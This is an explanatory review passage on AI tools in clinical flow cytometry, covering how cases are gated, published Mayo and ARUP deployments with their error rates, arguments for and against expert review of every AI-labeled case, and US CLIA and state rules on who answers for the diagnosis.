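# Expert review in AI-assisted hematopathology: why it remains and how to define, document and audit it

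## How a flow cytometry case is diagnosed and where AI enters

Flow cytometry is a laboratory test that passes cells one by one through laser light and measures which marker proteins each cell carries. Hematopathologists, the physicians who diagnose diseases of the blood, bone marrow and lymph nodes from laboratory evidence, use it to identify leukemias and lymphomas and to look for cancer cells that survive treatment. The test produces far more data than anyone can read, and some laboratories now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort the cells or to pick out samples that need more testing. A hematopathologist remains responsible for the diagnosis. How much that physician can catch in review depends on what the AI produced and who has already worked on the file.

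### From tube to report

A routine blood count might show that a 68-year-old man has too many lymphocytes, the white cells that include B cells and T cells. In *Hematopathology Practice in the Digital Era*, Pozdnyakova (2025) describes the usual workup as a blood count, followed by a blood smear examined under a microscope and then, depending on the findings, flow cytometry, a bone marrow biopsy and genetic tests.

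In the flow cytometry laboratory, a technologist dissolves the red cells in the man's sample, checks that the remaining cells are separate from one another, and adds an antibody panel, a chosen set of antibodies that each bind one marker protein and carry their own fluorescent dye. Most markers are named by a "CD" number, such as CD19, which marks B cells. ARUP Laboratories, a national reference laboratory, screens every blood and marrow sample with three tubes of ten antibodies each, according to *Clinical Validation of a Real-Time Machine Learning-based System* (Zuromski, Durtschi and colleagues, 2024). The Mayo Clinic's follow-up test for chronic lymphocytic leukemia (CLL), a common and usually slow cancer of mature B cells, needs only one ten-antibody tube.

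Next, during acquisition, the cytometer draws the cells past its lasers in single file and records how brightly each dye glows and how each cell scatters the light, which is a guide to its size and graininess. Each recorded particle is called an event and takes up one row in the data file. Most events are cells, though some are debris or two cells stuck together. ARUP collects about 250,000 events per tube. *Artificial Intelligence Enhances Diagnostic Flow Cytometry Workflow* (Salama, Otteson and colleagues, 2022) reports 1.2 million events for the Mayo test, with 13 measurements on each, so a single patient's file holds close to 16 million numbers.

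Nobody can look at 13 dimensions at once, so the technologist plots two measurements at a time, with one dot per event, and draws a boundary around the dots that belong together. This step is called gating. Early gates remove debris and pairs of cells stuck together, and later ones isolate the lymphocytes, then the B cells among them. Another plot compares kappa and lambda, two alternative pieces of the antibody that a B cell displays on its surface. *An Update on Flow Cytometry Analysis of Hematological Malignancies* (Holl, Kapinsky and Larbi, 2025), written by employees of the cytometer maker Beckman Coulter, explains that normal B cells are a mixture of kappa and lambda cells, whereas a cancerous population shows only one of the two.

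Suppose nearly all the man's B cells are kappa cells, and that they also carry CD5, show CD20 dimly and show CD200 brightly. This pattern of markers, called an immunophenotype, is typical of CLL. Descriptions like "dimly" and "brightly" are less precise than the measurements they summarize. CAP's *Is it Magic?*, an article from the College of American Pathologists, notes that laboratories often describe quantitative data with terms such as "dim" or "variable", and that the line between a positive and a negative marker depends on the operator.

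The immunophenotype is not enough for a diagnosis either. Mantle cell lymphoma, a different cancer that usually needs different treatment, also consists of B cells that typically carry CD5, so the laboratory may run a second panel to distinguish the two. Sometimes a genetic test settles the diagnosis. *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* (Seheult, Otteson and colleagues, 2025) reports a Mayo case in which a test found a fusion of the CCND1 and IGH genes in about 77% of cell nuclei, confirming mantle cell lymphoma.

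Flow cytometry also needs fresh, living cells and does not show their shape. Holl and colleagues add that it cannot classify an acute leukemia without genetic testing. The hematopathologist therefore reads the flow result alongside the microscope slide, the genetics and the patient's history. Alnoor, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular Pathology, Artificial Intelligence, and New Technologies in Hematologic Diagnostics*, treat this combination as the foundation of diagnosis in the field. An AI tool whose only input is the cytometry file has none of that context. When the findings agree, or the hematopathologist has explained why they do not, the hematopathologist releases the final report, a step called sign-out.

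### Who does what

The technologist prepares and runs the sample, does most of the gating, and is often the first to notice that a case needs more tests. According to Pozdnyakova, highly qualified technologists analyze the data, and a pathologist then verifies the analysis. At ARUP, both technologists and pathologists interpret the screening tubes. If they find more than 15% myeloid blasts, the immature cells that multiply in acute myeloid leukemia (AML), the laboratory runs further panels.

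The hematopathologist checks the plots, interprets the immunophenotype in light of the rest of the case, and signs the case out. The laboratory director oversees the test as a whole, making sure that the laboratory has validated the panel, instruments and software, that the controls pass, and that the staff are competent. One physician may hold both posts. AI adds to the director's work. At ARUP, medical directors and laboratory staff review charts of their model's performance to look for failures and drift. Drift is a change over time in the incoming data, or in what the data mean, that can make a model less accurate.

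Because of this division of labor, the reviewer described in the literature on "human-in-the-loop" AI may not be a physician. The term refers to an arrangement in which no AI result takes effect until a named person has reviewed it. In Mayo's CLL workflow, a technologist corrects the AI's labels event by event. A hematopathologist who follows in the usual order of work receives a file that the AI has already labeled and the technologist has already corrected.

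### Twenty cells in a million

After treatment, the problem becomes detecting measurable residual disease (MRD, also called minimal residual disease), the small number of cancer cells that remain. In CLL, MRD predicts how long patients live and how long they remain free of progression. Chiu, Seheult and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-enhancement of flow cytometry data*, note that physicians increasingly weigh a negative result when they consider stopping therapy. A false positive or false negative can therefore change a patient's care.

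The Mayo laboratory requires a cluster of at least 20 events with an abnormal immunophenotype before it will measure a residual CLL population. With 1,000,000 events analyzed, that is

20 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.00002 = 0.002%.

The test's limit of detection is 0.001% (10 events). The laboratory may report a result between 0.001% and 0.002% (20 events) as suspicious or equivocal.

At this threshold, normal events outnumber abnormal ones by about 50,000 to 1, and 20 abnormal events barely form a visible cluster on a crowded plot. The count also varies by chance. If cells enter the cytometer at random, an expected count of 20 has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5, which is 22% of the count before anyone has drawn a gate. The same blood could easily give 16 events on one run and 24 on the next. When Seheult and colleagues analyzed three diluted samples at the 0.002% level, three times each,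 the spread within each set of three ran from 7% to 24% of the mean. In one of their routine cases, the AI found 17 genuine CLL events, and the case fell below the cut-off.

Treatment can also change the cells themselves by stripping CD20 from them. MRD is harder to detect in AML. *Putting the I in AML* (De Marchi, Ciotti and colleagues, 2026) explains that the leukemia's immunophenotype shifts between diagnosis and relapse, and that its blasts resemble the normal young cells a recovering marrow produces. Manual analysis of a CLL MRD case takes an experienced technologist 10 to 15 minutes. According to Chiu and colleagues, the expertise and computing required have generally confined flow cytometry MRD testing to large academic centers and reference laboratories. Largely for these reasons, developers started working on MRD early.

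### Measuring accuracy

The same four measures appear in every study of these tools. A hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, 100 of them with disease, is enough to define these measures.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI positive | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| AI negative | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

- Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the AI calls positive: 90 ÷ 100 = 90%. Computer scientists call it recall.
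- Specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it calls negative: 855 ÷ 900 = 95%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of positive calls that are right: 90 ÷ 135 = 67%. Its other name is precision.
- Negative predictive value is the share of negative calls that are right: 855 ÷ 865 = 98.8%.

The two predictive values depend on how common the disease is. If the same tool is used on 1,000 cases of which only 20 have disease, it will find 18 and raise 49 false alarms, so its positive predictive value drops to 27%. Overall accuracy, the share of all calls that are right, can mislead even more. Only 113 of the 3,464 samples in ARUP's validation set were AML, so a program that called every sample negative would have been 96.7% accurate.

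A study's accuracy figures also depend on whether it counts cases or events. A tool that catches all 20 abnormal events in a million and has a specificity of 99.9% per event will still mislabel about 1,000 normal events, so only 2% of the events it labels cancerous will be cancerous. Salama and colleagues encountered a version of this problem. Their first network had an event-level specificity above 99.9%, but in cases with fewer than 1,000 abnormal events its counts correlated only loosely with the expert's (0.70), with an offset of 74 events in a test whose cut-off is 20. A second network, trained only on low-count cases, raised the correlation to 0.96 but recognized only 81% of individual abnormal events in such cases.

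### What the AI puts out

AI tools for flow cytometry are best classified by their output, because the output determines what a reviewer has to check. Developers train or test all of these tools against a "ground truth", the answers they treat as correct. These answers are nearly always earlier human judgments.

Some tools label single events. The Mayo network uses an event's 13 measurements to assign it to one of 14 classes, such as CLL cell, T cell, granulocyte or debris. Its developers trained and tested it on about 257 million events from 202 treated patients, using one trained expert's gating as the ground truth. The results appear as ready-made gates in the software the technologists already use, so a reviewer can inspect each population and move events between them. The drawback is that these tools need labeled events, and the review *Deep Learning in Hematology* describes annotating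 individual cells as extremely labor-intensive.

Mayo's newer pipeline, CCADDAS, needs less expert labeling. It groups similar events into clusters, reduces the number of events in the file, and scores how far events differ from those in 29 negative control samples. Experts had to define the normal cell populations, but the pipeline identifies cancer cells by how much they differ from normal ones.

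A second approach assigns one class to the whole case, such as AML or a lymphoma subtype. Training needs only one label per sample, usually the diagnosis on record. De Marchi and colleagues cite one such model that reached a sensitivity of 94.6% for AML and 98.2% for B-cell acute lymphoblastic leukemia. Labels from routine records are easy to obtain but not always exact. *Self-explaining artificial intelligence for the classification of B cell non-Hodgkin lymphoma* (2026) notes that lymphoma categories have changed over the years, and CAP asks what a developer should do with a report that reads "consistent with" or "suspicious for". A case label is also harder to check than a gate because the reviewer does not see the cell populations behind it, unless the developers add some form of explanation.

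Triage tools identify which cases to read first or which need another panel. Simonson, Lee and Wu (2022), in *Potential for Process Improvement of Clinical Flow Cytometry*, trained a classifier to predict from the screening panel whether their laboratory should order the extra panel that separates CLL from mantle cell lymphoma. ARUP's tool flags probable AML so that technologists can start the additional tests sooner. It condenses the data from each of the three tubes into a 32-by-32 grid, uses a set of decision trees to turn the grids into a score between 0 and 1, and flags cases that score above 0.9.

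The labels for ARUP's tool came from old reports. A pathologist annotated about 6,000 of them by hand, and a text classifier trained on those annotations labeled the rest. Labels produced this way contain errors. When a pathologist at ARUP reviewed 13 apparent false positives from routine use, four were real AMLs that the triage model had identified correctly and a later text classifier had mislabeled.

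The most recent tools draft report text. In *Enhancing Clinical Workflow Efficiency in Flow Cytometry Reporting with LLMs*, Tavolara, Meyer and colleagues (2026) adapted an open language model, Llama 3.1, to write interpretations of a Mayo panel that tests for immune deficiency, not cancer. They had 14,015 sets of results, each paired with a pathologist's report, and checked the drafts against both the laboratory values and the pathologists' reports.

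One pathologist then signed out 20 cases in a simulation of the laboratory's system. Using the drafts cut sign-out time by 29% on average, though three cases took longer. The pathologist rated 17 drafts as perfect but found a significant false statement in one and significant omissions in two. The drafts were less reliable on abnormalities that were rare in the data, which is a weakness in a diagnostic tool. The time saving is promising but preliminary, because the test involved only one reader and 20 cases.

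Developers are working toward the same thing in blood cancer. In VJHemOnc's interview *SmartCytoFlow 2.0* (2025), the hematologist Adrian Mosquera-Orgueira described a platform that labels a sample as tumor or normal and then generates text explaining the prediction. Mosquera-Orgueira gave no performance figures.

### What laboratories use today

Published clinical use of AI in flow cytometry is limited. By August 2025, two laboratories had published implementations, although Pozdnyakova wrote that month that nobody had.

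ARUP put its AML triage tool into production on June 12, 2023. Over about the next ten months, its positive predictive value was 94% and its sensitivity was 69%, down from 77% in validation, so it missed almost a third of AMLs. That is tolerable for a triage flag because unflagged cases still get ordinary review in their usual order, but it would be unacceptable in a tool that issued diagnoses. The flag has not been shown to speed up results. Zuromski and colleagues found no significant change in turnaround time, and several other improvements to the laboratory's workflow in the same period make the comparison hard to interpret.

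Mayo introduced its event-labeling network for CLL MRD in 2024. In routine use, analysis took 4.2 minutes on average, down from 10.5 minutes by hand. CAP Today, the magazine of the College of American Pathologists, reports that the laboratory has since moved to CCADDAS, which went live for multiple myeloma MRD in late 2025 and then for CLL. In a research comparison on 227 CLL specimens, Chiu and colleagues found that manual analysis time fell from 9.0 minutes to 0.9. Mayo has also built versions for two acute leukemias, but as of spring 2026 the AML version had not yet been validated.

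Both laboratories developed their tools in house for their own panels and instruments. Seheult and colleagues expect that any other laboratory would have to train and validate a model on its own data. As of mid-April 2026, De Marchi and colleagues found no AI tool for flow cytometry authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The automated flow assays that the FDA has cleared count T and B cell subsets and stem cells but do not diagnose blood cancer. On the published evidence, case-level classifiers and report-writing language models are still at the research stage.

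## Deciding whether an expert must review every case

Supporters of expert review usually give four reasons for it: AI fails on diseases outside its training, a diagnosis needs evidence that the cytometry file lacks, a wrong result can start or stop toxic treatment, and someone must be answerable for the report. However, experts often disagree with one another, and in some areas AI working alone has outperformed people, including those using AI.

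Some of the four claims are reasons for a person to check the AI's labels in every file. Others are only reasons to make a physician responsible for every report, which a laboratory could do without anyone reopening every file. The most detailed public record of what checking achieves comes from the Mayo Clinic's CLL MRD test.

### The Mayo system

A technologist opens the patient's file in Infinicyt, the commercial program the laboratory previously used to gate every case by hand, and starts the neural network from a script. The network labels a million events in about 12 seconds. Seheult and colleagues run the main network on every case and the low-count network only on files with fewer than 1,000 predicted abnormal events. The technologist then corrects the labels and saves the file. The AI-only result is the network's output before correction, and the reviewed result is the saved file.

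The training data explain many of the network's errors. They came from 202 treated patients, 142 with residual CLL and 60 without, so the network learned what CLL looks like after treatment but had few examples of heavy disease. Its developers also tuned it to avoid missing CLL cells, even if that meant more false alarms. They reasoned that a reviewer can readily correct events wrongly marked as CLL, whereas cancer cells labeled normal are extremely hard to find among millions of others.

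### What reviewers changed in 874 cases

Between May and November 2024 the laboratory ran 874 routine cases through this workflow. Measured against the reviewed result, the AI-only result had a sensitivity of 97%, a specificity of 59%, a positive predictive value of 73% and a negative predictive value of 95%, and it missed 13 positive cases. The only published counts are the 874 total cases and the 13 missed cases. The other counts in the table below are approximate, reconstructed from the published rates, which are consistent with about 470 positive and 404 negative cases.

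| Reconstruction | Reviewed result positive | Reviewed result negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-only result positive | 457 | 166 | 623 |
| AI-only result negative | 13 | 238 | 251 |
| Total | 470 | 404 | 874 |

Because of rounding, the number of positive cases could be anywhere from about 459 to 473, but the number of false alarms would still be between 165 and 170.

On these numbers, reviewers reversed the AI's call in 179 cases, or one in five, and 166 of those reversals corrected a false positive. If the laboratory had reported the AI's results without review, about 41% of the patients whose reviewed result was negative would have received a positive report.

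The size of the file makes high specificity difficult. With a cutoff of 20 events, the network must mislabel fewer than 20 of a million normal events to avoid a false positive, an error rate below 1 in 50,000. A person looking at the plot can see whether 30 marked events cluster like a real population or are scattered around the edges of other populations. The network does not make that comparison because it labels each event separately.

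Five of the 13 missed cases were B-cell disorders that lacked CD5, which is typical of CLL. Seven had CD5 but were otherwise atypical. Their CD20 and CD22 expression was moderate, whereas it is dim in CLL. Their CD43 was absent or partial, and four of them lacked CD200. Only the case with 17 genuine events, three short of the cutoff, was typical CLL.

A count of positives and negatives also hides errors in the estimated amount of disease. In some other cases, the network found enough abnormal events for a positive call but estimated the disease at below 0.1%, while the reviewed result was above 1%. The table counts these cases as correct, even though the AI-only estimate was less than a tenth of the reviewed result.

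The 59% figure is not a general measure of AI in flow cytometry, because the data come from one laboratory, one antibody panel and a narrow model that its developers had tuned for sensitivity. In the published peer review, one reviewer called the specificity modest and asked which cell features produced the false alarms. Seheult and colleagues replied that they had optimized the network for a high negative predictive value, and listed improvements they were trying. They did not identify the features, so it is hard to predict how many false alarms a better model would remove.

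The reviewer's answer also served as the truth, so real CLL cells that a reviewer wrongly dismissed appear in the table as a false alarm by the AI, and a miss that a reviewer accepted appears as a correct negative. Wrong dismissals cannot explain much of the gap, because the AI's true specificity would reach 90% only if reviewers had been wrong in about 140 of the 166 reversals. Accepted misses are harder to rule out. When senior staff re-examined 84 cases that the laboratory had reported as negative, they found one missed cancer, which also lacked CD5.

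The reviewers in this study were technologists, so the figures measure what a technologist's review adds to the AI, but not how much a hematopathologist would add after that.

### Diseases outside the training data

The most striking error occurred in the 240-sample validation before routine use. In one patient's file, an expert found 418,567 abnormal events with the immunophenotype of mantle cell lymphoma, and the genetic test described earlier confirmed the diagnosis. The network had labeled 400,080 of those events, nearly 96%, as normal B cells. A population that large dominates the plot in a test that analyzes about a million events. The expert corrected the result on review.

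A simple count of right and wrong calls might have missed this error. The other 18,487 abnormal events far exceeded the cutoff of 20, so if the network marked even a small share of them as CLL, the AI-only result was positive. It would then have counted as correct even though it named the wrong disease and reported only a fraction of the true amount.

The network can only choose among the classes it learned from patients with treated CLL. Mantle cell lymphoma cells are mature B cells, and the network classified most of them as normal B cells. More training on CLL would not fix this. High accuracy on typical cases does not reveal this error, which is the best reason to have an expert review files that seem routine.

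Seheult and colleagues compare their results with those of DeepFlow, a commercial program for the same test that has a similar weakness. DeepFlow agreed with expert gating in 96% of cases but had difficulty with atypical immunophenotypes, particularly in CLL with an extra copy of chromosome 12, where the cells carry more of the B-cell markers and less CD43 than usual.

A broader model might remove many of these errors. Twelve of the 13 missed cases were something other than typical CLL, and a developer could add such cases to the training data. Mayo's newer pipeline, CCADDAS, scores departures from normal, so it can in principle flag a cancer that was not in its training data. Chiu and colleagues report an area under the curve of 0.98 for this score, meaning that it ranks a CLL population above background B cells about 98% of the time. This result is encouraging, but it measures how well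 the score separates CLL from normal cells, not how well it detects mantle cell lymphoma or CD5-negative disease.

Unusual cells are also not always cancerous. *AI In Leukemia Diagnostics* (Das and Das, 2026) lists regenerating marrow and therapy-related changes among the populations that even experts gate inconsistently. New treatments will add to these populations, and Seheult and colleagues expect that therapy with engineered immune cells (CAR T cells) could complicate CLL MRD testing in new ways. Broader training will therefore reduce the number of unfamiliar cases but not eliminate them. The argument for universal review then depends on whether software can recognize the remaining cases and pass them to a person. Mayo's drift monitor raised alerts on three mantle cell cases in routine use, which suggests that software can sometimes do this.

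### Evidence the cytometry file lacks

The mantle cell case needed a genetic test, and diagnosing acute leukemia depends even more on evidence beyond cytometry. De Marchi and colleagues explain that the current World Health Organization classification has dropped the 20% blast threshold for AML with certain genetic abnormalities, including *NPM1* mutations. A patient with 12% blasts has AML if the cells carry an *NPM1* mutation, but usually does not if they carry none of these abnormalities. A program given only the cytometry file cannot apply this rule, however accurately it counts blasts.

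Das and Das describe the hematopathologist as a "validator–integrator" who checks the AI's gates and then reconciles them with the slides, the genetics and the patient's treatment. They say the physician decides whether a population the AI has flagged is diagnostically meaningful, an artifact, a sign of regeneration or clinically indeterminate. This describes the work well, but it does not show that only a person can do it.

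AI can already infer some of the missing evidence. De Marchi and colleagues cite a model that predicts the molecular subtype of AML from flow data, and another that estimates *NPM1* status from how cells look on a smear, with an area under the curve of 0.92. MARLIN, a neural network, classifies acute leukemias from chemical marks on DNA within about two hours of a sample's arrival. De Marchi and colleagues caution that predictions from smears cannot replace the molecular tests that define AML. A laboratory could still use the predictions to decide which of those tests is most urgent.

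The need for other evidence also does not by itself require anyone to recheck the gates. A hematopathologist could compare an unreviewed flow result with the slide and the genetics, and sign the case out if they all agreed. But when the flow result and the slide conflict, the hematopathologist has to open the flow file to find out which is wrong.

MRD testing needs less outside evidence than a first diagnosis because the disease has already been identified and the laboratory is measuring how much of it remains. But the laboratory cannot rely completely on the existing diagnosis, since the mantle cell lymphoma and the CD5-negative disorders all arrived as samples for a CLL test.

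### What a wrong result can do

A CLL MRD result matters most when it directly guides treatment. *Measurable Residual Disease-Guided Therapy for Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia* (Munir, Girvan, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned patients to MRD-guided treatment with ibrutinib plus venetoclax, to ibrutinib alone, or to an older combination of chemotherapy and an antibody. Patients in the MRD-guided group had significantly better outcomes than those in either of the other groups, according to CLL Society's *Guiding CLL Therapy with Measurable Residual Disease Testing* (2025). Limited access to MRD testing still restricts how many patients have treatment that depends on it.

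A false negative in this setting can lead a physician to stop drugs while cancer remains, and a false positive can keep a patient on drugs, with their side effects, for no benefit. Without review, the Mayo results would have included far more false positives than false negatives. Missing a lymphoma of another type is a different problem because the patient may need entirely different treatment.

Review at Mayo takes little time relative to these harms. The laboratory handles roughly 1,500 CLL MRD cases a year, and at 4.2 minutes each the work takes about 105 hours. If the pattern of the 874 cases held for a full year, technologists would catch about 22 missed positives and 285 false alarms, or one error for every 20 minutes of review. A hematopathologist's review would add to that time, but skipping a check that changes one result in five seems hard to justify.

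Review can also cause harmful delays. De Marchi and colleagues point out that any delay in acute promyelocytic leukemia, a form of AML, carries an immediate risk of death. If an AI flags a possible case at night, the laboratory should send the warning immediately rather than wait for a reviewer, and it can still require review before the final report.

No study has yet shown that AI-assisted review of flow cytometry data changes what happens to patients. When a peer reviewer asked Seheult and colleagues to discuss the effect on treatment and outcomes, they declined to claim one and replied that this would need separate studies, with data on how people perform without AI. The argument from patient harm is therefore based on known error rates and on what physicians do with the results.

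### Someone to answer for the result

When a result turns out to be wrong, the oncologist needs to reach a person who can reopen the file, work out what happened and correct the report, and the patient is owed an explanation. A program can help investigate and correct the error, but it cannot have an obligation to a patient or lose a professional license. The law also imposes duties on particular people and laboratories, whether or not one accepts this argument.

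However, a laboratory can be responsible for results without a physician checking every case, and laboratories already rely on automation this way. Alnoor and colleagues cite an evaluation suggesting that laboratories using the CellaVision DM96, an instrument that photographs and sorts blood cells, could safely reduce manual review of routine smears. The laboratory remains responsible for the results because it has tested the instrument, sets the rules for its use and investigates its failures. Laboratories could one day handle flow cytometry the same way.

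The opposite arrangement, in which an expert signs every report but cannot properly review the cases, is worse. Suppose a hematopathologist signs 80 reports a day from AI-labeled files, with no time to open them and no way to see what the AI changed. The laboratory knows whom to blame, but the patient is no safer. Accountability is a reason for expert review only if the expert has the time, access and authority to disagree with the AI.

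### How well experts agree

All of this assumes that the expert's answer is better than the AI's, but experts don't always agree with each other. In MRD testing for B-cell acute lymphoblastic leukemia, a fast-growing cancer of immature B cells, published concordance between human readers ranges from 74% to 93%. As in AML, the leukemic cells can resemble the young cells of a recovering marrow, and experienced readers disagree about which cells are leukemic.

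Microscopy has the same problem. De Marchi and colleagues give a kappa of about 0.5 for agreement between observers on manual blast counts, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Blast counts of 10% and 20% are diagnostic boundaries, so two competent observers can give the same patient different diagnoses.

Reviewers can still disagree when they start from identical AI labels. In Mayo's precision tests, two operators differed over whether certain borderline events were debris or living cells, so they measured different percentages of CLL in one sample, though both called it positive. In a separate exercise, four technologists who reviewed the AI's labels on 14 cases almost always reached the same positive or negative answer. The AI may have made them more consistent, but they may also have agreed because they all started from the same gates.

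A neural network with fixed settings gives the same result every time for the same file, which is an advantage in a test that follows patients for years. But it would also have classified those 400,080 mantle cells as normal every time. Disagreement among experts is a reason to doubt any single reader, and a laboratory could respond by adding a second reader just as reasonably as by using fewer readers.

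The larger difficulty is that, with expert gating as the standard, an AI can at best match the expert, because every disagreement counts as the AI's mistake. The Mayo data therefore could not have shown the network to be better than its reviewers, but an independent test could. Chiu and colleagues note that molecular methods can detect CLL at levels down to one cell in a million, well below what flow cytometry usually reaches. Mayo has compared its antibody panel with one such test, clonoSEQ, and found high concordance. Where the AI-only and reviewed results differ, comparing both with clonoSEQ would show which was right.

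### AI alone against physicians with AI

Recent classifiers perform as well as experts on well-defined tasks. Alnoor and colleagues cite a deep-learning model that matched or exceeded pathologists in classifying mature B-cell cancers from complete flow files, without manual gating. De Marchi and colleagues cite another that identified AML with 98.15% accuracy across laboratories that used different antibody panels. Such differences have been one of the main obstacles to using a model outside the laboratory that built it.

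Figures like these can depend on which cases the model had to classify. De Marchi and colleagues describe an algorithm that predicts the type of acute leukemia from routine blood tests. Researchers tested it on 6,206 patients in 20 centers. Its area under the curve for AML was 0.94, but only at a confidence cutoff that left 71% to 93% of cases unclassified. Without the cutoff, it was 0.84. A laboratory has to report on every patient, so an expert still needs to review the cases that a model leaves unclassified. De Marchi and colleagues also found hundreds of AML models in early development and none in prospective clinical evaluation, although ARUP's triage flag was already in routine use by then.

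Evidence from elsewhere in medicine is more challenging. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents challenge one another's conclusions before settling on a diagnosis. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On 325 emergency department cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

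The system began with only the patient's complaint and had to choose which questions to ask and which tests to order. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that the system's tests cost an estimated one-half to one-third as much as those the physicians chose. The cases were simulations, and the physicians were generalists, whereas a hematopathologist works within a specialty and sees the same kinds of file every day. The study therefore does not show that AI would outperform a hematopathologist at flow cytometry, but it weakens the assumption that a physician will always be needed to combine a history, test results and a changing list of possible diagnoses.

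A physician and an AI together may not do better than the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from medicine and many other fields. People with AI did considerably better than people without it (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is the difference between two groups in standard deviations). But the combination did worse, on average, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

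Combining people with AI gave better results than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with (g = 0.46), but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the difference. In both, the AI was right 73% of the time. When classifying bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help. When identifying fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better by accepting every AI answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Showing participants an explanation or a confidence score made no significant difference on average.

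The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and many participants were students or online workers with no expertise in the task. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular laboratory. A laboratory can still use the pattern by testing whether its experts or its AI are better alone. At Mayo, the technologists were better than the network by the only standard available, and combining people with AI tends to help when the people are better alone.

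The Mayo workflow also differs from most of the experiments, in which the AI and the person each make a complete decision and the person then makes the final one. Mayo's network does the sorting, which is slow by hand, and the technologist concentrates on whether the suspicious cells form a real population. Vaccaro and colleagues think that dividing a task this way, with the AI doing only the parts it does clearly better, might work better than having both do all of it. Only three of the experiments they found had tried this, and the average gain was too uncertain to show whether it does.

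### If the AI were more accurate

The argument from unfamiliar diseases depends most on current error rates. Broader training and reliable warnings would weaken it. Seheult and colleagues envision a network that handles typical cases independently and sends uncertain ones to an expert.

The argument from patient harm also depends on error rates. When mistakes can seriously harm patients, the best procedure is the one that makes the fewest serious mistakes, which at Mayo is currently the AI with a reviewer. If an AI became reliably better than its reviewers, the risk of harm would be a reason to limit when reviewers could overrule it.

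Greater accuracy on cytometry files would barely weaken the argument from missing evidence, because even a perfect count of blasts does not show which mutations they carry. An AI would weaken the argument more if it read the slides, the genetic results and the patient's history together, and showed the kind of performance in blood cancer that Microsoft has reported in general medicine.

Someone would still need to be answerable for results however accurate the AI became. That need supports having a named physician who can investigate and correct a result, but it does not by itself justify expert review of every case.

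Laboratories would also still need to measure the AI's performance, a need the usual four claims don't cover. Mayo knows its network's error rates only because people checked the network's results. A laboratory that stopped checking could not tell whether a new drug, a new batch of antibodies or a change in its patients had made the model less accurate. Checking a well-chosen sample of cases may be enough for this purpose.

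None of this yet justifies dropping review for a tool with the error rates of Mayo's first network. About one in four of its positive calls was wrong, and the reviewer called about one in 19 of its negative cases positive, so both kinds of call need checking. A laboratory with a newer model would need to know both of that model's error rates in its own patients before it could justify reviewing fewer cases.

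## Establishing who answers for the diagnosis

Hematopathologists customarily sign out leukemia and lymphoma cases in the United States, but federal law does not require them to check every flow cytometry file. The law makes a laboratory director responsible for the test and requires the director to decide, in writing, whether anyone must review a result before the laboratory reports it. A laboratory that wants expert review of every AI-labeled case therefore has to set that rule itself. State law, payment rules and accreditation add further duties, and physicians have their own reasons to be careful because they could be sued.

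### The federal laboratory rules

The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) apply to any facility that examines material from the human body to help diagnose, prevent or treat disease. Such a facility needs a federal certificate, a quality program and qualified staff. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) enforces the rules. The regulations do not mention AI and, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026), have stayed substantially unchanged since they took effect in 1992.

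Flow cytometry for leukemia and lymphoma is high-complexity testing under CLIA, so a laboratory that performs it must fill five posts. One person may hold several of them.

| Post | Who may hold it | What the person answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory director | A physician with laboratory experience, or a board-certified doctoral scientist | The whole operation, including validation, staffing and reporting |
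| Technical supervisor | A physician or scientist with experience in the specialty | The choice of method, its validation and the competence of staff |
| Clinical consultant | A licensed physician, or a doctoral scientist qualified to direct the laboratory | Advice to the ordering physician on what a result means for the patient |
| General supervisor | An experienced member of the laboratory staff | Daily supervision of testing and reporting |
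| Testing personnel | Staff with the required laboratory education | Running the test and following the laboratory's procedures |

CLIA reserves none of these posts for a hematopathologist. A flow cytometry laboratory could in principle fill all five without a physician.

The director may delegate most duties but remains responsible for making sure people carry them out. If a technologist accepts a wrong AI label, the director therefore has to answer for the procedure, training and validation behind that decision. When CMS revokes a laboratory's certificate, federal law bars its owners and operators, who under the regulations generally include the director, from running any laboratory for two years.

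CLIA requires the director to specify in writing which procedures each person may perform, whether that person needs supervision, and whether a consultant or the director must review results before the laboratory reports them. The director must therefore make a decision about review, but CLIA leaves the content of that decision to the director. A director who has never made it for AI-labeled files has a compliance problem, even if a hematopathologist reviews them all.

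The same regulations are much stricter about tissue. A pathologist or similarly qualified specialist must sign every tissue report, and an electronic signature counts only if the person who examined the tissue and made the diagnosis authorized it. CLIA has no equivalent rule for flow cytometry. When a hematopathologist combines a flow result and a bone marrow biopsy in one report, the signature rule applies because of the biopsy.

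### Where a physician becomes necessary

State licensing laws generally treat diagnosing disease as the practice of medicine. A laboratory scientist can report a population of kappa-positive B cells that carry CD5, but calling it mantle cell lymphoma is a diagnosis. This distinction is harder to apply in practice because many flow cytometry reports contain both findings and diagnoses. A laboratory that releases AI-written interpretations without a physician runs a greater legal risk under these laws than one that releases only cell counts.

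Some states now have laws specifically on AI. Since September 2025, Texas has allowed health care practitioners to use AI for diagnosis only if they review the records it creates to the state medical board's standard and tell patients about its use. An AI-drafted interpretation would very likely count as such a record, but it is less clear whether a file of AI-labeled events would.

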